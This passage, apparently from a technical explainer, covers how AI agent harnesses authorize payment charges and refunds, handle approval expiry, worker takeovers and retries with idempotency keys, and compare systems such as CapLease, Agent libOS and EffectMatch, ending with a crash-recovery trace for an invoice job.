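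A longer expiry time would leave more time for the facts to change. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the company blocks a vendor just after someone approves a payment to it. It seems better to ask for approval only when the job is near the front of the queue.

The expiry time should limit when a charge may start, but the harness should still be able to check the charge's outcome after that time. If the first request went out at 17:59 and its reply got lost, a retry at 18:05 under the same key still refers to the charge the manager approved.

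### When a worker loses its lease after the approval

Worker A gets the manager's approval, then freezes before sending the charge. Its lease runs out and worker B takes over. If the approval is tied to A, B has to request another. The manager recognizes the charge and approves it again. Then A resumes, and there are two valid approvals for one invoice.

The payment service doesn't check fencing tokens, so it could accept both charges. The system should therefore attach the approval to the charge and keep the current worker's name in a separate entry that changes when another worker takes over.

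### CapLease: one identity for a charge and its retries

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents CapLease, a system along these lines that addresses a weakness of single-use approvals. A harness that rejects reused approval tokens may still issue a new one when the agent repeats its request, and the customer then pays twice even though each token worked only once.

The researchers tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions with unclear outcomes, in 10,152 runs. The agents made an equivalent request again in 39.8 per cent of the runs. The rate was 58 per cent after a lost acknowledgement, 46 per cent after a timeout and 24 per cent after a delegation or restart.

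CapLease identifies an authorization by three things:

authorization = (action, confirmation, budget).

The action includes the user, the operation, all its details and the resource. The confirmation is the specific occasion when the manager agreed, and the budget is the number of times the action may happen, usually once. Two separately approved charges of 180 euros to C-417 therefore stay distinct, while repeated requests under one approval lead to the same stored record.

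1. **Issue.** The ledger creates the record, or returns the existing one if the agent makes the request again.
2. **Prepare.** The ledger checks that the approval hasn't expired and that nobody has revoked it. It then reserves the one permitted use and creates an idempotency key from the record's identifier. If several workers try this at once, only one succeeds.
3. **Commit.** The worker sends the charge with that key, and the ledger stores the receipt.

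If the worker crashes after step 2, its replacement continues from the prepared record and resends the charge with the same key. A new worker can't create a second authorization just by being new, because a change of worker has to update the existing record or else get a new confirmation. The approval still works only once, but it limits the number of charges instead of the number of requests. With a budget of b,

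charges made ≤ uses prepared ≤ uses issued ≤ b.

The first inequality holds only if the payment service honours the key. In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the software at twelve points, CapLease caused no duplicate effects with a service that honoured keys. Duplicates occurred with a service that ignored them.

A plain server ledger with the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the stored state, not the token's form. CapLease also has to recognise when two differently worded requests mean the same thing. In a test with 324 equivalent pairs, it mistakenly treated 0.9 per cent as different actions when it had rules written for each tool, and 13.9 per cent without those rules.

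CapLease can't help if the harness shows the manager a new card while the first charge is unresolved, because a second confirmation counts as a new authorization with a new key. The harness should therefore check for an unresolved charge before it asks for any approval.

The three systems treat a lost reply quite differently.

| System | What happens after the reply gets lost |
| --- | --- |
| CapLease | Resends the charge under the same approval and key |
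| Agent libOS | Doesn't resend automatically; looks for a receipt if it can, and otherwise stops for a person |
| EffectMatch | Doesn't resend automatically; a later retry needs new approval |

CapLease's approach is the most useful while the payment service still recognises the key. Once the key may have expired, which can happen after 24 hours at Stripe, Agent libOS's cautious approach makes more sense.

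### Does permission to charge include permission to refund?

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a system in which one part decides whether an action may go ahead and four others enforce the decision on networks, identities, devices and data. A rule that allows an action under some condition "implicitly authorizes the compensation" if the condition later stops being true. An action that can't be compensated needs explicit permission beforehand. Tallam argues for the design but has tested only the core that makes the decisions.

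Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, also argue that permission to spend money should include the remedy. In their example, an agent pays a holding deposit on an apartment, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history. A security monitor correctly stops the job, and the user loses the deposit. Another company's agent can't carry out a remedy that exists only in the first agent's plan, so Bhatia and Neuman would put it in the token passed between the agents. That wouldn't recover a forfeited deposit, so in such cases they want the user to choose which loss to accept before the system stops.

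Agent libOS, by contrast, records whether an effect can be rolled back but doesn't compensate for it. Zhang writes that any compensation would need its own authorization. EffectMatch also treats compensation as a new action that needs new approval.

One problem with implied permission is that somebody has to decide what counts as compensation. If nobody has specified a compensating action, Perera and colleagues' system has a language model choose one. Under implied permission, the model's choice would count as already approved.

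The better rule depends on the action.

| Compensation | If the original permission covers it | If it needs separate permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund 180 euros for a cancelled invoice | The customer gets the refund promptly | The customer may wait all weekend for the manager |
| Undo a volume deletion within Railway's 48-hour delay | The data comes back as it was | The 48 hours may run out first |
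| Restore an old backup after a deletion | The backup may overwrite newer bookings | Someone can save the newer bookings first |
| Delete a volume that the job created | A colleague may have stored data there since | The company pays a little longer for an unused volume |

In the first two rows, the harness knows the exact compensation in advance, and doing it is unlikely to damage anyone's later work. The manager could approve it together with the charge. On the approval card, the manager would read that the job may refund this charge in full, once, to the same payment card, if the database rejects the payment record because the invoice has been cancelled. The refund would have its own permission and key, as Agent libOS requires, but nobody would have to wait for the manager. The compensations in the last two rows depend on what other people have done in the meantime, so the job should ask.

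Bhatia and Neuman also worry that easy refunds could make developers careless about letting agents guess. They suggest counting every compensation against the agent's record, even when the compensation works. They present this as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the effect in agents.

### The invoice job through a crash, a takeover and a retry

The trace below combines CapLease's record with a lease, a version check and a final look at the payment service, as in Praxa. The payment service accepts idempotency keys.

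| Time | What happens | What the record shows afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17:40 | The manager approves charging C-417 180 euros for invoice 2291, version 7, and one full refund if the invoice turns out to be cancelled | Charge: issued, expires 18:00. Refund: issued, conditional |
| 17:50:00 | Worker A takes a 60-second lease | Holder: A. Fencing token: 12 |
| 17:50:05 | A checks the version and the expiry time, then prepares the charge | Charge: prepared, key "invoice-2291-charge". Invoice: being charged |
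| 17:50:06 | A sends the charge and crashes; the payment service charges the card | No change |
| 17:51:00 | The lease runs out while all other workers are busy | Holder: none. Charge: still prepared |
| 18:03:00 | Worker B takes over and finds a prepared charge without a receipt | Holder: B. Fencing token: 13 |
| 18:03:05 | B resends the same request with the same key | Charge: prepared, second attempt |
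| 18:03:06 | The payment service returns the original result without charging again | Charge: committed, receipt stored |
| 18:03:08 | B looks up the charge and finds 180 euros from C-417 | Charge: verified |
| 18:03:10 | B writes the payment record with token 13 | Invoice: paid. Refund: withdrawn |
| 18:03:12 | B sends the email under its own key, and the email service accepts it | Email: accepted. Job: done |

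The approval expired three minutes before B took over, but A had prepared the charge in time, so B could finish it without asking the manager again. If A had crashed before preparing the charge, B would have found an expired approval and an unused record, and the manager would have received a new approval card.

If the payment service ignored keys, B couldn't safely resend the charge at 18:03:05. B would look for the charge in the service's list and, if it found nothing, mark the charge as unknown and hand the job to a person. The invoice would stay marked as "being charged" so nobody could start a second charge.
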